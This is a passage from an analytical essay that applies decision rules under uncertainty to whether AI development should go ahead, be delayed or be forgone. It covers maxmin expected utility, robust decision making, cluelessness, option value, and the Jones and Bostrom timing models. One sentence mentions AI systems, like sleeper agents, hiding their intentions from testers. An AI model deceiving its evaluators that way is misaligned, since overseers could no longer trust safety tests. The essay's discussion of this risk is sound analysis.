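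The rule is the same as expected value if the set contains only one probability, and the same as maximin if it contains every probability from 0 to 100%. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet two conditions, along with a few ordinary ones, chooses as if she had a set of probabilities and looked only at the lowest expected value. The first condition, uncertainty aversion, is that if she is indifferent between two options, she thinks a random mixture of them is at least as good as either. For example, a player who is indifferent between red and black in Urn I is glad to let a coin decide between them. The second is that mixing two options with the same guaranteed payoff must not change their order. This is weaker than the rule that Savage's followers accept, because mixing the options with the same gamble may change their order.

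The proof doesn't establish which probabilities the evidence allows, and the rule is very sensitive to the most alarming one. If one adviser persuades the minister to widen her range to 60%, the lowest expected value of delaying falls to −4, and under the rule she should forgo the technology. In *Maximal cluelessness*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2019) thinks rationality may permit such extreme pessimism but surely doesn't require it.

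He also cites proofs that following the rule can lead people to avoid free information. Suppose somebody draws a ball from Urn I and tosses a fair coin, keeping both results hidden. A ticket pays $100 for heads with a red ball or tails with a black one. The ticket has a 50% chance of winning whatever the mix in the urn, so a player who follows the rule values it at $50 and prefers it to $40 in cash. But if she sees the coin first, the ticket becomes a bet on red after heads or on black after tails. Either bet has a lowest expected value of $0, so she will prefer the cash. She would therefore pay up to $10 not to look at the coin before choosing.

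### A disaster that only the technology could prevent

Forgoing the technology may be less safe than the minister's table implies. Cowen expects AI to help with other existential risks, and there might be a disaster that only the technology could avert in time. If so, delaying it would be as bad as forgoing it, because it would arrive too late.

| Option | Safe | Catastrophic | Needed to avert a disaster |
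|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Delay and test | 80 | −60 | −1,000 |
| Forgo | 0 | 0 | −1,000 |

The worst outcome is now −1,000 for every option, so maximin ranks them equally. A common way to break the tie is to compare the next-worst outcomes. These are 100 for going ahead, −60 for delaying and 0 for forgoing, so by this rule the minister should go ahead.

Under minimax regret, the answer also changes, and she should now go ahead. If a disaster strikes that the technology would have averted, delaying and forgoing each have a regret of 1,100, more than the 1,000 for going ahead into a catastrophe. By Hurwicz's rule, she should go ahead if she gives any weight to the best case. Adding one column to the table causes all these changes, however unlikely the disaster is. If a critic then adds a slightly worse catastrophe, in which going ahead leads to a loss of 1,001, then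 by maximin she should not go ahead after all.

The principle of indifference has a similar weakness, because a radical agnostic can change the probability of extinction by listing more futures. Rules without probabilities avoid the false precision of numbers like 1% or 50%, but someone can still decide the answer by choosing which futures to list.

Even a rough probability helps with far-fetched columns. If there is a 1% chance of a disaster that only the technology could avert, expected value favours going ahead over delaying when the risk of catastrophe is below about 3.2%, instead of 2.1%. If the chance is one in a million, the threshold hardly moves. Maxmin expected utility also gives sensible results. Suppose the minister still puts the risk of catastrophe between 1% and 20%, and the chance of such a disaster at no more than 1%. The lowest expected values are −120 for going ahead, about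 41 for delaying and −10 for forgoing, so she should still delay. She should go ahead only if she can't rule out a chance of more than about 16% that the technology will be needed.

### Robust decision making

The minister's table already set out what might happen and what she could do about it. In practice people have to work these out themselves, and this is usually most of the work. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the next one hundred years*, describe robust decision making, a method for doing this that they developed at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The method grew out of RAND research in the early 1990s. Lempert and Popper recall that they were then working separately on problems such as climate change and eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies, and had no forecasts they could trust for either.

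The method uses computers to test policies against many possible futures instead of predicting which one will come. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) explains it through a study published in 2000 by David Robalino and Robert Lempert, who wanted to know whether governments that tax carbon should also subsidize energy-efficient technology.

1. They built a computer model of a varied population whose decisions about energy affect the economy and the climate, which in turn affect the population's later decisions.
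2. They chose three policies to compare, a carbon tax, a subsidy, and a combination of the two.
3. They set plausible limits for the quantities in the model. They knew some well, such as the 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air before industrialization. Others they could only place within a range. Their measure of how strongly energy costs affect economic growth, for example, could be anywhere from 0 to 0.1.
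4. The possible combinations were far too many to run, so they used a search algorithm to pick out 1,611 that represented the rest. They then found the five quantities that mattered most to the decision, and varied those while holding the others at their average values.
5. They ran each policy in each of the resulting futures and calculated its regret.
6. They looked for the conditions under which each policy had low regret.
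7. They went back to the full set of combinations to look for futures in which their conclusions failed. If an analyst finds such failures, she can revise the policies and repeat the process.

Robalino and Lempert found that the combined policy could do better than a tax alone if people's preferences vary and either the new technologies become much cheaper or better as more people use them, or people learn about the technologies by adopting them. They also mapped how the best policy depends on the chance of high damage from climate change and the chance that the economy departs from textbook assumptions in such ways. The combined policy is better when both chances are moderate or large. A politician can use this result without knowing either probability exactly, just as the minister can choose to delay if she is sure only that the risk lies between 3% and 50%.

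In slides about the method, Lempert (2015) recommends looking for policies that are robust rather than optimal, and that people can adapt as they learn more. He and his colleagues define a robust policy as one that does well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures. They say that the method reduces a complicated problem to a few important trade-offs, which people must then weigh for themselves. They don't claim that it identifies the best policy.

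Its usefulness depends on the model. Climate researchers can check many of the relationships in their models against measurements. For a technology with no precedent, the computer would run thousands of variations on its programmers' assumptions, and any danger the programmers left out would be missing from every simulated future.

### Good enough in most futures

Supporters of the method usually recommend a rule that Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, call robust satisficing. People should first ask what outcome would be good enough, then choose the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances.

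Suppose the minister decides that an expected value of 50 is good enough. Delaying achieves this at every probability from 1% to 20%, while going ahead achieves it only up to about 4.5% and forgoing never does, so she should delay. But if she insists on 85, only going ahead ever meets her standard, and only when the risk is below about 1.4%. Under the rule she should then go ahead, even though doing so has an expected value of −120 if the risk is 20%. A minister who sets a high standard could therefore use a rule designed for safety to justify a reckless choice.

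Mogensen and Thorstad are more sympathetic to the rule, but they raise a deeper problem with the phrase "widest set of circumstances". Calling one set of probabilities wider than another requires a way to measure them. Suppose the minister extends her range down to 0.1% and asks only which option is best over more of it. Lempert has cited an older rule of this kind, the domain criterion, as an inspiration. Going ahead is best from 0.1% to 2.1%, which is about a tenth of the range if she counts in percentage points. If she counts in multiples, so that the step from 0.1% to 1% is as large as the step from 1% to 10%, it is about 57%. Van Fraassen's cube factory shows the same problem in the principle of indifference, which the people this rule is intended for distrust.

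Savage made the related objection that if the minister can weigh the probabilities in her range against one another, she can also average them. Giving equal weight to each percentage point from 1% to 20% produces an average of 10.5%, which she could have used in an ordinary expected value calculation.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible answer based on Joyce's view of imprecise credences, which holds that the whole range of probabilities is the right response to the evidence and that no single probability in it is the correct one. If so, a measure of how much of the range supports an option is not a probability of anything. They aren't sure how convincing this is, partly because people who use robust decision making often describe the probabilities as unknown, as if there were a correct one to find. The answer also fails for anyone who measures sets of futures instead of sets of probabilities,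 because exactly one future will happen.

They also ask why people should look for an option that is good enough in most circumstances rather than one that is best in most. They answer with an analogy from the study of elections, treating each probability in the range as a voter. The domain criterion is like an ordinary election, in which each voter backs one favourite, and robust satisficing is like approval voting, in which each voter backs every acceptable candidate.

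In an ordinary election, similar candidates can split the vote. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a policy that combines a tax with a subsidy, and 40% prefer a tax alone. If somebody offers two versions of the combined policy, with a larger and a smaller subsidy, each might get 30%, and the tax alone would win. Under approval voting, most people who accept one combined policy would accept the other, so the split wouldn't change the result. This matters for policy because anyone can divide an option into as many versions as they like.

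The protection works only if "good enough" means the same thing whatever the alternatives are. Lempert and colleagues usually define it by regret, so an extra option can change which policies count as satisfactory, as the hazard study did for the minister. They prefer regret because decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish afterwards. Mogensen and Thorstad recommend a fixed standard instead, especially for global catastrophes. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable and no policy could have prevented it, every policy would have zero regret even though the outcome was catastrophic.

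They don't think the case for robust satisficing is complete, since some other way of voting might be better than both. Its supporters also can't point to a record of success in long-term policy, because the method is only a few decades old and nobody has seen how decisions made with it turn out after a century.

### When neither option is better throughout the range

A more permissive rule, which philosophers call maximality, rejects an option only if some other option has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. If the minister's range is 1% to 20%, delaying is better than forgoing the technology at every probability, so the rule rejects forgoing it. Below 2.1%, going ahead is better than delaying, and above 2.1% it is worse, so the rule permits both. If she could raise the bottom of her range to 3%, the rule would permit only delaying.

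Mogensen thinks that every known rule for ranges of probabilities has faults, and that maximality is too plausible to dismiss. One of its faults is that it can permit an option that isn't best at any probability. Suppose a shorter delay is worth 90 if the technology is safe and −600 if it is catastrophic. Going ahead is better than the shorter delay if the probability of catastrophe is below about 2.4%, and the full delay is better if it is above about 1.8%, so the shorter delay is never the best option. But maximality permits it because neither alternative is better throughout the range. A person who follows maximality may also refuse both of Elga's bets and give up a certain profit.

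The rule permits many actions when people know very little. Philosophers call it cluelessness when someone can't tell which of two actions would have better consequences overall. Mogensen illustrates this with a story told by a priest at the cathedral in Passau, whose predecessor, Johann Kühberger, said he had saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube when they were both boys.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, argues that cases like Kühberger's aren't a problem for decisions. Helping an old woman across the road will delay other people by a few seconds and change which children they conceive, and one of those children could become a murderous dictator. But not helping her could lead to a dictator in the same way. Neither story is more plausible, so we should give them equal probability, and their effects on the expected value of helping cancel out. Greaves grants that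 the principle of indifference fails in general, but thinks some restricted version of it must be right in such cases.

In a 2006 article on the same problem, Cowen defended the stronger claim that the unforeseeable effects themselves largely cancel, at least for important actions. Greaves disagrees. If an action has many independent effects, each equally likely to be good or bad, the typical size of their total grows with the square root of their number. With 10,000 effects of one unit each, the expected total is zero, but the actual total is typically about 80 units in one direction or the other.

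Other cases don't have this symmetry. The Against Malaria Foundation saves children's lives by distributing bednets. This may also raise the population, or lower it if parents respond by having fewer children, and a larger population might strain the environment or speed up invention. Each side has specific arguments of different kinds, and there is no agreed way to weigh them. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness, and no version of the principle of indifference applies to it. The long-run effects of AI seem to be another example, because the arguments from harmless inventions and from displaced species are far from symmetrical. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is an even bigger problem than she thinks.

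Mogensen argues from complex cluelessness that someone with suitably imprecise credences needn't prefer the Against Malaria Foundation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, even if she cares only about doing the most good. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the first saves a young child's life for about $4,500, while the second spends about $7,500 on average to grant the wish of one seriously ill child. But if the distant future matters enough, even a minute effect on the probability of human extinction outweighs the lives saved, and nobody knows whether bednets raise or lower that probability. Neither charity is then better throughout her range of credences, so the maximality rule doesn't require her to prefer either. Mogensen admits that he can't prove her credences should be that imprecise, and he thinks the same difficulty affects projects that aim to reduce the risk of extinction.

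These cases differ from ties, where one can simply pick, because a small improvement to one option doesn't settle the choice. A donkey between two equally good bales of hay should go to the left one if somebody adds a carrot to it. But if the minister's option of going ahead becomes slightly better, so that it is worth 105 in the safe case, it is still worse than delaying at probabilities above about 2.6%, and neither option is better throughout her range. Greaves considers a stricter rule, which permits an option only if no other option is better at any probability in the range. Under that rule, the minister may neither go ahead nor delay. Greaves finds it more promising to say that there is no fact about which option is permissible, because this would explain why such choices feel so uncomfortable.

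She isn't certain that the discomfort is justified. People face the same mixture of conflicting arguments when they decide whether to go to war, have children or give up caffeine, and most of them use their judgement without feeling paralysed. The climate ethicist John Broome recommends much the same for policy, telling people to keep to expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values". Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, gives this approach some theoretical support. She argues that imprecise evidence should make people uncertain about what to believe, and that this amounts to a kind of precise view. If the minister gives three-quarters of her confidence to advisers who say 5% and a quarter to advisers who say 20%, she can use the weighted average, 8.75%, and she should delay. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *Should you go with your best guess?*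 defends the opposite view, that beliefs can rationally stay indeterminate and that cluelessness then becomes much harder to avoid.

If the second view is right, a radical agnostic about AI may well have a range in which neither going ahead nor holding back is better at every probability. Maximality would then permit her either to go ahead or to wait. Cowen concluded that "we should take the plunge", which is stronger than saying that we may. To reach that conclusion, he needs either a reason to exclude the higher probabilities from the range or a reason for going ahead that doesn't depend on them.

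## Going ahead, waiting and learning

Cowen claims on Marginal Revolution that the old stasis is ending anyway. This might be a reason for going ahead that doesn't depend on how likely a catastrophe is. On that reading, he is comparing two uncertain futures and preferring the one with AI. That isn't the safe uncertainty fallacy, because he doesn't have to say that either future is safe.

### Two uncertain paths

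Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the comparison in more detail. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of disease and ageing. If nobody builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, those deaths will continue, and humanity will still face existential risks from other technologies. Superintelligence would bring serious risks of its own, but it might cure diseases and reduce the other dangers. Bostrom likens humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. The operation might be fatal, but the patient will die of the disease without it. He therefore thinks comparing AI to Russian roulette is misleading.

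An argument of this kind can succeed even if AI is quite dangerous. Suppose that without advanced AI there is a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe this century, and that AI would halve that risk but add a 10% risk of its own. The total risk with AI is 10% + 0.9 × 10%, or 19%, so going ahead is slightly safer. If AI's own risk is 12%, the total is 20.8%, and going ahead is slightly more dangerous. The comparison therefore needs a rough estimate of the risk from AI, and a radical agnostic says nobody can give one.

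There are also alternatives to going ahead besides the stasis that Cowen describes. A war over Taiwan could end American hegemony without making anyone build more capable AI. Similarly, a tenant whose lease is about to end has to move, but she doesn't have to take the first flat she sees. Mowshowitz makes the same point about Cowen's plane when he recommends working on airplane safety before anyone boards.

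Supporters of a slowdown often accept that stasis is impossible. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 but grants that nobody can prevent it for ever. Cowen doubts that even a delay is possible. A friend asked him what could stop AI or slow it significantly, and he answered in The Free Press in August 2026, "Not much." He thinks some AI companies may go bankrupt, but that the technology will keep growing, as the internet did after the dot-com crash. If he is right, advising people to take the plunge makes little difference, because they will take it anyway.

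Others who want to go ahead think AI progress could easily be stopped. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on a surge of investment that a pause would end and that would be very hard to restart. He thinks never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. Cowen's view implies that a pause would be futile, so he and wolajacy can't both be right about how easily AI progress can be stopped.

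### Growth and the long run

Cowen gave a more general argument for progress in his book *Stubborn Attachments* (2018). He thinks societies should try to maximize sustainable economic growth, because small differences in growth rates compound into enormous differences in living standards. In Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)* (2018), he says that if growth over the past thousand years had been a percentage point lower, everyone would now be in extreme poverty. A difference of one percentage point a year compounds to a factor of about 21,000 over that time.

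The book also responds to cluelessness about the distant future. Cowen recommends pursuing goals big enough to stand out above the "froth" of uncertainty, and he thinks growth is one of them. This is reasonable advice for a government that wants to cure a disease or end a famine. It is less helpful with AI, because avoiding extinction is also big enough to stand out.

Cowen's views about the future also make extinction count for more. He rejects discounting people's well-being just because they live later, since at a discount rate of 5% or 7% a nickel today could be worth more than the world's existence a few centuries from now. Suppose that civilization will last another 500 years and that AI would make every year much better. A five-year delay would then lose at most 1% of that future's value, so it would be worth accepting if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about one percentage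 point. If civilization will last 50,000 years, a reduction of 0.01 percentage points would be enough. Cowen told Wiblin that he expected civilization to last for centuries but not for 50,000 years, so on his view a delay would lose a larger share of the future's value than in the 50,000-year case, but still a small one.

Cowen's example of the past thousand years is about a permanently lower growth rate, which would reduce future wealth far more than a delay would. He also expects human bottlenecks to limit the increase in growth from AI to roughly half a percentage point, from about 2% a year to about 2.5%, according to a description of one of his talks reproduced in *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). If a five-year delay postponed that increase, people would be about 2.5% poorer in every later year than without the delay, a loss equal to about 15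 months of growth at 2% a year.

### The Faust parameter

In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), Scott Aaronson, who was then working on AI safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in return for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own might be as high as 0.02.

Some readers took this for his estimate of the risk. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), Aaronson explained that it wasn't, but gave about the same figure when asked for an estimate. He saw a roughly 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and he favoured going ahead "with extreme caution".

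If only survival matters, those two probabilities cancel, and the other benefits of AI make going ahead better than giving up AI. But this doesn't show that going ahead now is better than going ahead later. The Faust parameter doesn't show this either. Someone whose limit is 2% would accept a 1% risk if the only alternative were never to learn the answers. If a year's work would reduce the risk to 0.1%, she might well prefer to wait.

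Aaronson also gives an example of caution doing harm. In the 1970s and 1980s, activists who feared meltdowns and radioactive waste helped make nuclear power slow and expensive to build. He thinks this increased reliance on fossil fuels and contributed to climate change. He concedes that the warming might yet turn out to do good by preventing an ice age. The example is a good reason to ask what people will do instead when a technology is restricted. It counts more against restrictions with no planned end than against a delay meant to answer a particular question.

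### When a rival might not wait

Cowen argues that an American delay would let China build advanced AI first. Suppose an American system would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe if built now and 5% after a delay, while a Chinese one would carry 15%. If q is the probability that China builds advanced AI first during the delay, the risk from waiting is 0.15q + 0.05(1 − q). Waiting is safer if this is below 10%, which means q must be below 50%.

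Cowen would put q high, because he sees no prospect of an international agreement. Alexander, who puts the chance of a well-designed pause by both countries at 40%, would presumably put it lower. But the argument also assumes that a Chinese system would be more dangerous than an American one. If both carry a 10% risk now, waiting is never riskier than going ahead, even if China is certain to win the race. Cowen could still object to losing the race because he wants American hegemony to continue. That is a reason to accept some risk, but people in other countries may not give it the same weight.

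A country or company with a long lead can use part of it to take precautions and still finish first. Bostrom thinks any lead among today's developers is only a few months. If American and Chinese projects are equally advanced when dangerous systems are near, he says, neither can stop alone without falling behind, but both might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors verify that they have done so.

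### What waiting is worth

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied the benefit of delaying choices that people can't undo, such as whether to develop a wilderness. A government that floods a valley for a dam can't get the valley back, but if it waits, it can still build the dam next year, when it may know more about what each option is worth. Preserving the valley therefore has an option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. This is a reason to hesitate even for a planner who cares only about the average outcome and so doesn't mind risk.

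Suppose a new technology has a 90% chance of being worth 100 and a 10% chance of causing a loss of 1,000. Going ahead now is worth 90 − 100, or −10, and abandoning the technology is worth 0. Waiting costs 20, but if the technology is dangerous, researchers have a probability s of discovering this in time to abandon it. Otherwise people go ahead after the delay. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × (1 − s) × 1,000 − 20 = 100s − 30

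| Chance of discovering a danger (s) | Go ahead now | Wait, then decide | Abandon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −30 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −10 | −5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −10 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | −10 | 70 | 0 |

Waiting is better than going ahead only if s is above 0.2, and better than abandoning the technology only if s is above 0.3. If people will learn nothing, the delay makes the outcome worse by 20 and leaves the danger unchanged. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't justify waiting. People who want a delay have to say what they expect to find out and be willing to stop if the news is bad.

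Learning can also justify a delay when going ahead already looks worthwhile. If the chance of danger is 5% instead of 10%, going ahead is worth 45 and waiting is worth 25 + 50s. Waiting is then better if s is above 0.4, though a minister who looked only at the 45 would go ahead.

The example can also test Cowen's claim that stasis is impossible. Suppose he is right, and abandoning the technology is worth −50 because of the other dangers it would have prevented. Going ahead, at −10, is now better than abandoning it. But waiting is worth 95s − 30, which is better than going ahead if s is above about 0.21. The threshold has hardly moved from 0.2, because people who wait still get the technology unless they discover a danger. So the argument against stasis is a strong objection to a permanent ban but a very weak one to a delay that teaches people something.

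It has more force if a delay might become permanent, as wolajacy fears. Suppose s is 0.5 and abandoning the technology is still worth −50. Waiting is then better than going ahead only if the chance of the delay becoming permanent is below about 31%. Bostrom describes one way a delay might become permanent. If the people in charge are always healthy and not very old, they and their successors may keep preferring to wait a little longer. Arrow and Fisher's planner doesn't have this problem, because she can count on being able to build the dam next year.

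False alarms also reduce the value of waiting. If researchers wrongly condemn a safe technology with probability f, waiting in the original example is worth 100s − 90f − 30. With s at 0.5, a 10% rate of false alarms lowers the value of waiting from 20 to 11, and a 25% rate makes waiting worse than abandoning the technology at the start.

The hardest quantity to estimate is s. If the danger only appears in systems more capable than any that exist, researchers who wait without building them may learn little. If an AI can hide its intentions from its testers, as Alexander's sleeper agents do, even building such systems may not teach them much. People who favour going ahead could use either point to argue that s is low. But in the original example a low s makes abandoning the technology the best choice, so they would also need to show that going ahead is better than abandoning it.

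### Slow adoption and fast growth

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study learning on a larger scale in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, many parts of the economy can adopt a new technology that raises productivity but might be disastrous. Society learns about the danger over time. Once a disaster happens, some users may be unable to go back to the old technology. Acemoglu and Lensman find that it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster as people become more confident that it is safe.

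They also find, surprisingly, that if the possible damage is proportional to the gain in productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. Faster improvement raises the damage that a disaster could do, and it makes the future larger relative to whatever people give up while they learn. The result might not hold if the damage had a fixed size. The case for a slow start also relies on people learning as time passes. If they could learn only by using the technology, it would be worth using some of it early as an experiment.

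Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much extinction risk faster growth could justify. In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year that people use it. They can stop using it at any time, keep what they have gained and face no further risk. He assumes that people today value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year.

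Another year of AI raises consumption by 10% but brings a 1% chance of losing everything. The extra year is worth the risk as long as people value a year of life at less than ten years' consumption. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the value they put on a year of life rises from six years' consumption, and they should stop when it reaches ten.

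How soon this happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much.

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Chance of extinction |
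|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

A planner should therefore accept a one-in-three chance of extinction if γ is 1, but only about one in 25 if γ is 2. Economists commonly use values in this range, and the evidence doesn't settle which is right. The answer is just as sensitive to the annual risk. If AI carries a 2% risk each year instead of 1%, people should stop when a year of life is worth five years' consumption. A year of life is already worth six, so they should never start, whatever γ is.

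Jones's model also depends on very fast growth. If AI adds only half a percentage point a year to growth, as Cowen expects, the same reasoning justifies using it only if the yearly risk of extinction is below about 1 in 1,200. Cowen could reply that an AI with such small effects is unlikely to kill anyone, or that its main benefits won't appear in growth figures. But he can't easily claim both that AI will have a modest effect on growth and that a short delay would sacrifice a great deal.

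The most important change to the model is to let AI extend people's lives as well as make them richer. As Bostrom notes, Jones finds that this greatly increases the risk worth accepting. Someone who already has plenty of money gains little from having more, but may gain a great deal from another fifty years to spend it.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones considers paying to make AI safer, not just whether to use it or stop. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. He concludes that spending at least 1% of national income each year on reducing the risk can be justified, even if future generations are given no weight.

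This conclusion depends on whether the spending would reduce the risk. One per cent of national income is about $900 per American. At $10 million per life, a year's spending is worth it if it lowers each person's chance of dying by about 1 in 11,000. That seems a small reduction to aim for when the risk is several per cent. But if researchers don't know how to make AI safer, even a very large budget might not achieve that reduction, and a large risk would then be no reason to spend the money.

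### When to have the operation

Bostrom's timing paper applies the comparison with surgery to people who are alive today. He deliberately leaves out future generations. In his simplest model, people can expect to live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, or 1,400 years if it succeeds, since it would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it increases life expectancy if

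(1 − risk of everyone dying) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%. The result therefore comes almost entirely from the assumption that superintelligence would end ageing.

Maximizing average life expectancy would also favor plans that few people would accept. For example, a plan certain to kill 96% of the population and give the rest 1,400 years each would raise the average from 40 years to 56. Bostrom doesn't offer the 97% figure as a policy, and his later models are more complicated.

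In those models, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk. The table gives some optimal delays from the first timing model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once |
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | 14.3 years |
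| 10% | launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Each yearly fall is a percentage of the current risk, so a 10% fall lowers a 20% risk to 18%. If research makes no progress, waiting brings no benefit. If it makes very fast progress, people don't need to wait long. The delays are longest when the risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily.

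Bostrom turns a life expectancy of 40 years into a constant 1 in 40, or 2.5%, chance of dying each year. At a starting risk of 20%, a year's delay lowers the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of the population die during that year and lose what was an 80% chance of a long life, so the loss is also about two points. This is why launching almost at once comes out best in the table.

But 2.5% is too high for the next few years. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the world's population. The average person has about 40 years left, but most of the deaths come late in that period. With 0.76% in the model and everything else unchanged, launching at once would be best only if the risk were below about 6%, instead of about 19%. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay would be roughly a decade instead of eight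 months.

The answer changes even more if the goal is humanity's survival rather than that of people alive today. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the danger of launching with the other existential risks humanity faces while it waits. Suppose those risks total 0.1% a year, and research again lowers the risk from AI by 10% a year. Humanity should then wait until the risk from AI falls to about 1%, which takes about 29 years if it starts at 20%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk, because ordinary causes will kill them if they wait.

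In *Full speed ahead* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's conclusions. He calls the acceleration of AI abhorrent in present circumstances and worries that, at 58, he may not live to 65 because of it. Bostrom's models would usually give someone his age more reason to hurry than they would give a younger person. But Häggström could accept the models and still reject Bostrom's conclusions if he thinks the risk is very high or cares about people who haven't been born.

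Bostrom then adds several complications. If people discount future years by 3% a year, very long lives are worth much less to them, so they should wait longer. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by only 1% a year, this discounting changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best choice is again to launch at once. If people also value each extra year of life somewhat less than the last, it is to wait about four years.

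He also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to be dangerous, because they can then study the system itself. In one of his scenarios, the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year for five years while developers build the system. It then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, and at 25% a year for the following year. The best plan is to pause for about 16 months once the system exists. If people could also control how fast they got there, the best plan would be what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means hurrying through the first five years to reach the stage where research is most productive, and then pausing.

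That advice depends on the burst of progress. If studying the finished system teaches researchers less than he expects, hurrying towards it gives up years of useful work and brings the danger closer. Developers would also have to recognize when to stop and be able to do so.

In his last model, developers don't know how dangerous the system is, but they can test it. A system with a 20% risk of catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time, and one with an 80% risk fails 80% of the time. A series of failures is strong evidence of a very dangerous system, but the tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. The best plan is then to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, rather than to fix a date in advance. As in the example of waiting, the tests are useful only if developers act on the results.

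Existing systems may also do harm during a pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares this harm with the protection that an extra month of research gives to later development. Suppose the remaining work carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a month of research would lower it by a fiftieth, or 0.2 percentage points. The month is worth taking if existing systems carry a risk below 0.2% a month. This assumes that the laboratory then continues exactly as it would have without the pause. If its computing power has grown in the meantime, it may move faster when it resumes, and some of the safety gained by waiting could be lost.

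## The precautionary principle and the burden of proof in AI policy

Environmental regulators had to make decisions about uncertain dangers long before AI laboratories did, and many appeal to a precautionary principle. People use that name for at least three different rules.

Governments agreed on the weakest version of the precautionary principle at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Under Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to put off a measure that is worth its cost. A minister who follows this rule can't use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, a mistake Hansson called the proof-seeking fallacy. She can still reject a measure because it would cost too much or wouldn't work.

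The second rule is that the burden of proof should fall on the people who propose a risky activity, not on the public. A group of scientists, lawyers and environmental activists declared this in 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Regulators already treat medicines this way. A company can't sell a new drug until it has shown in trials that the drug works and is safe enough.

Under the third rule, which the philosopher Neil Manson calls the catastrophe principle, a government must stop any activity that could cause a catastrophe. Evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely makes no difference, because an unlikely catastrophe is still possible.

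| Rule | Who has to prove something | What happens if nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty is no excuse | Nobody | The government may act or not |
| The proponent must show safety | People who want to go ahead | The activity waits |
| A possible catastrophe is enough | People who want to go ahead, who must rule catastrophe out | The activity never starts |

A campaigner can easily cite the Rio agreement and then argue from the third rule, which governments didn't accept there. Official texts don't always make the difference clear. The philosophers Carter and Peterson think the European Union's treaty is unhelpfully vague when it presents the principle as a rule for decisions. *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) reports the same complaint about current formulations in general.

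### Gardiner's conditions

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner looked for a version of the principle that was stronger than the Rio rule but would not forbid everything. He started from maximin, which compares options only by their worst outcomes, and limited it to cases that meet four conditions. He took the first three from the political philosopher John Rawls.

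1. People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes, or good reason to discount the ones they have.
2. They care little about anything they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes that they can hardly accept.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

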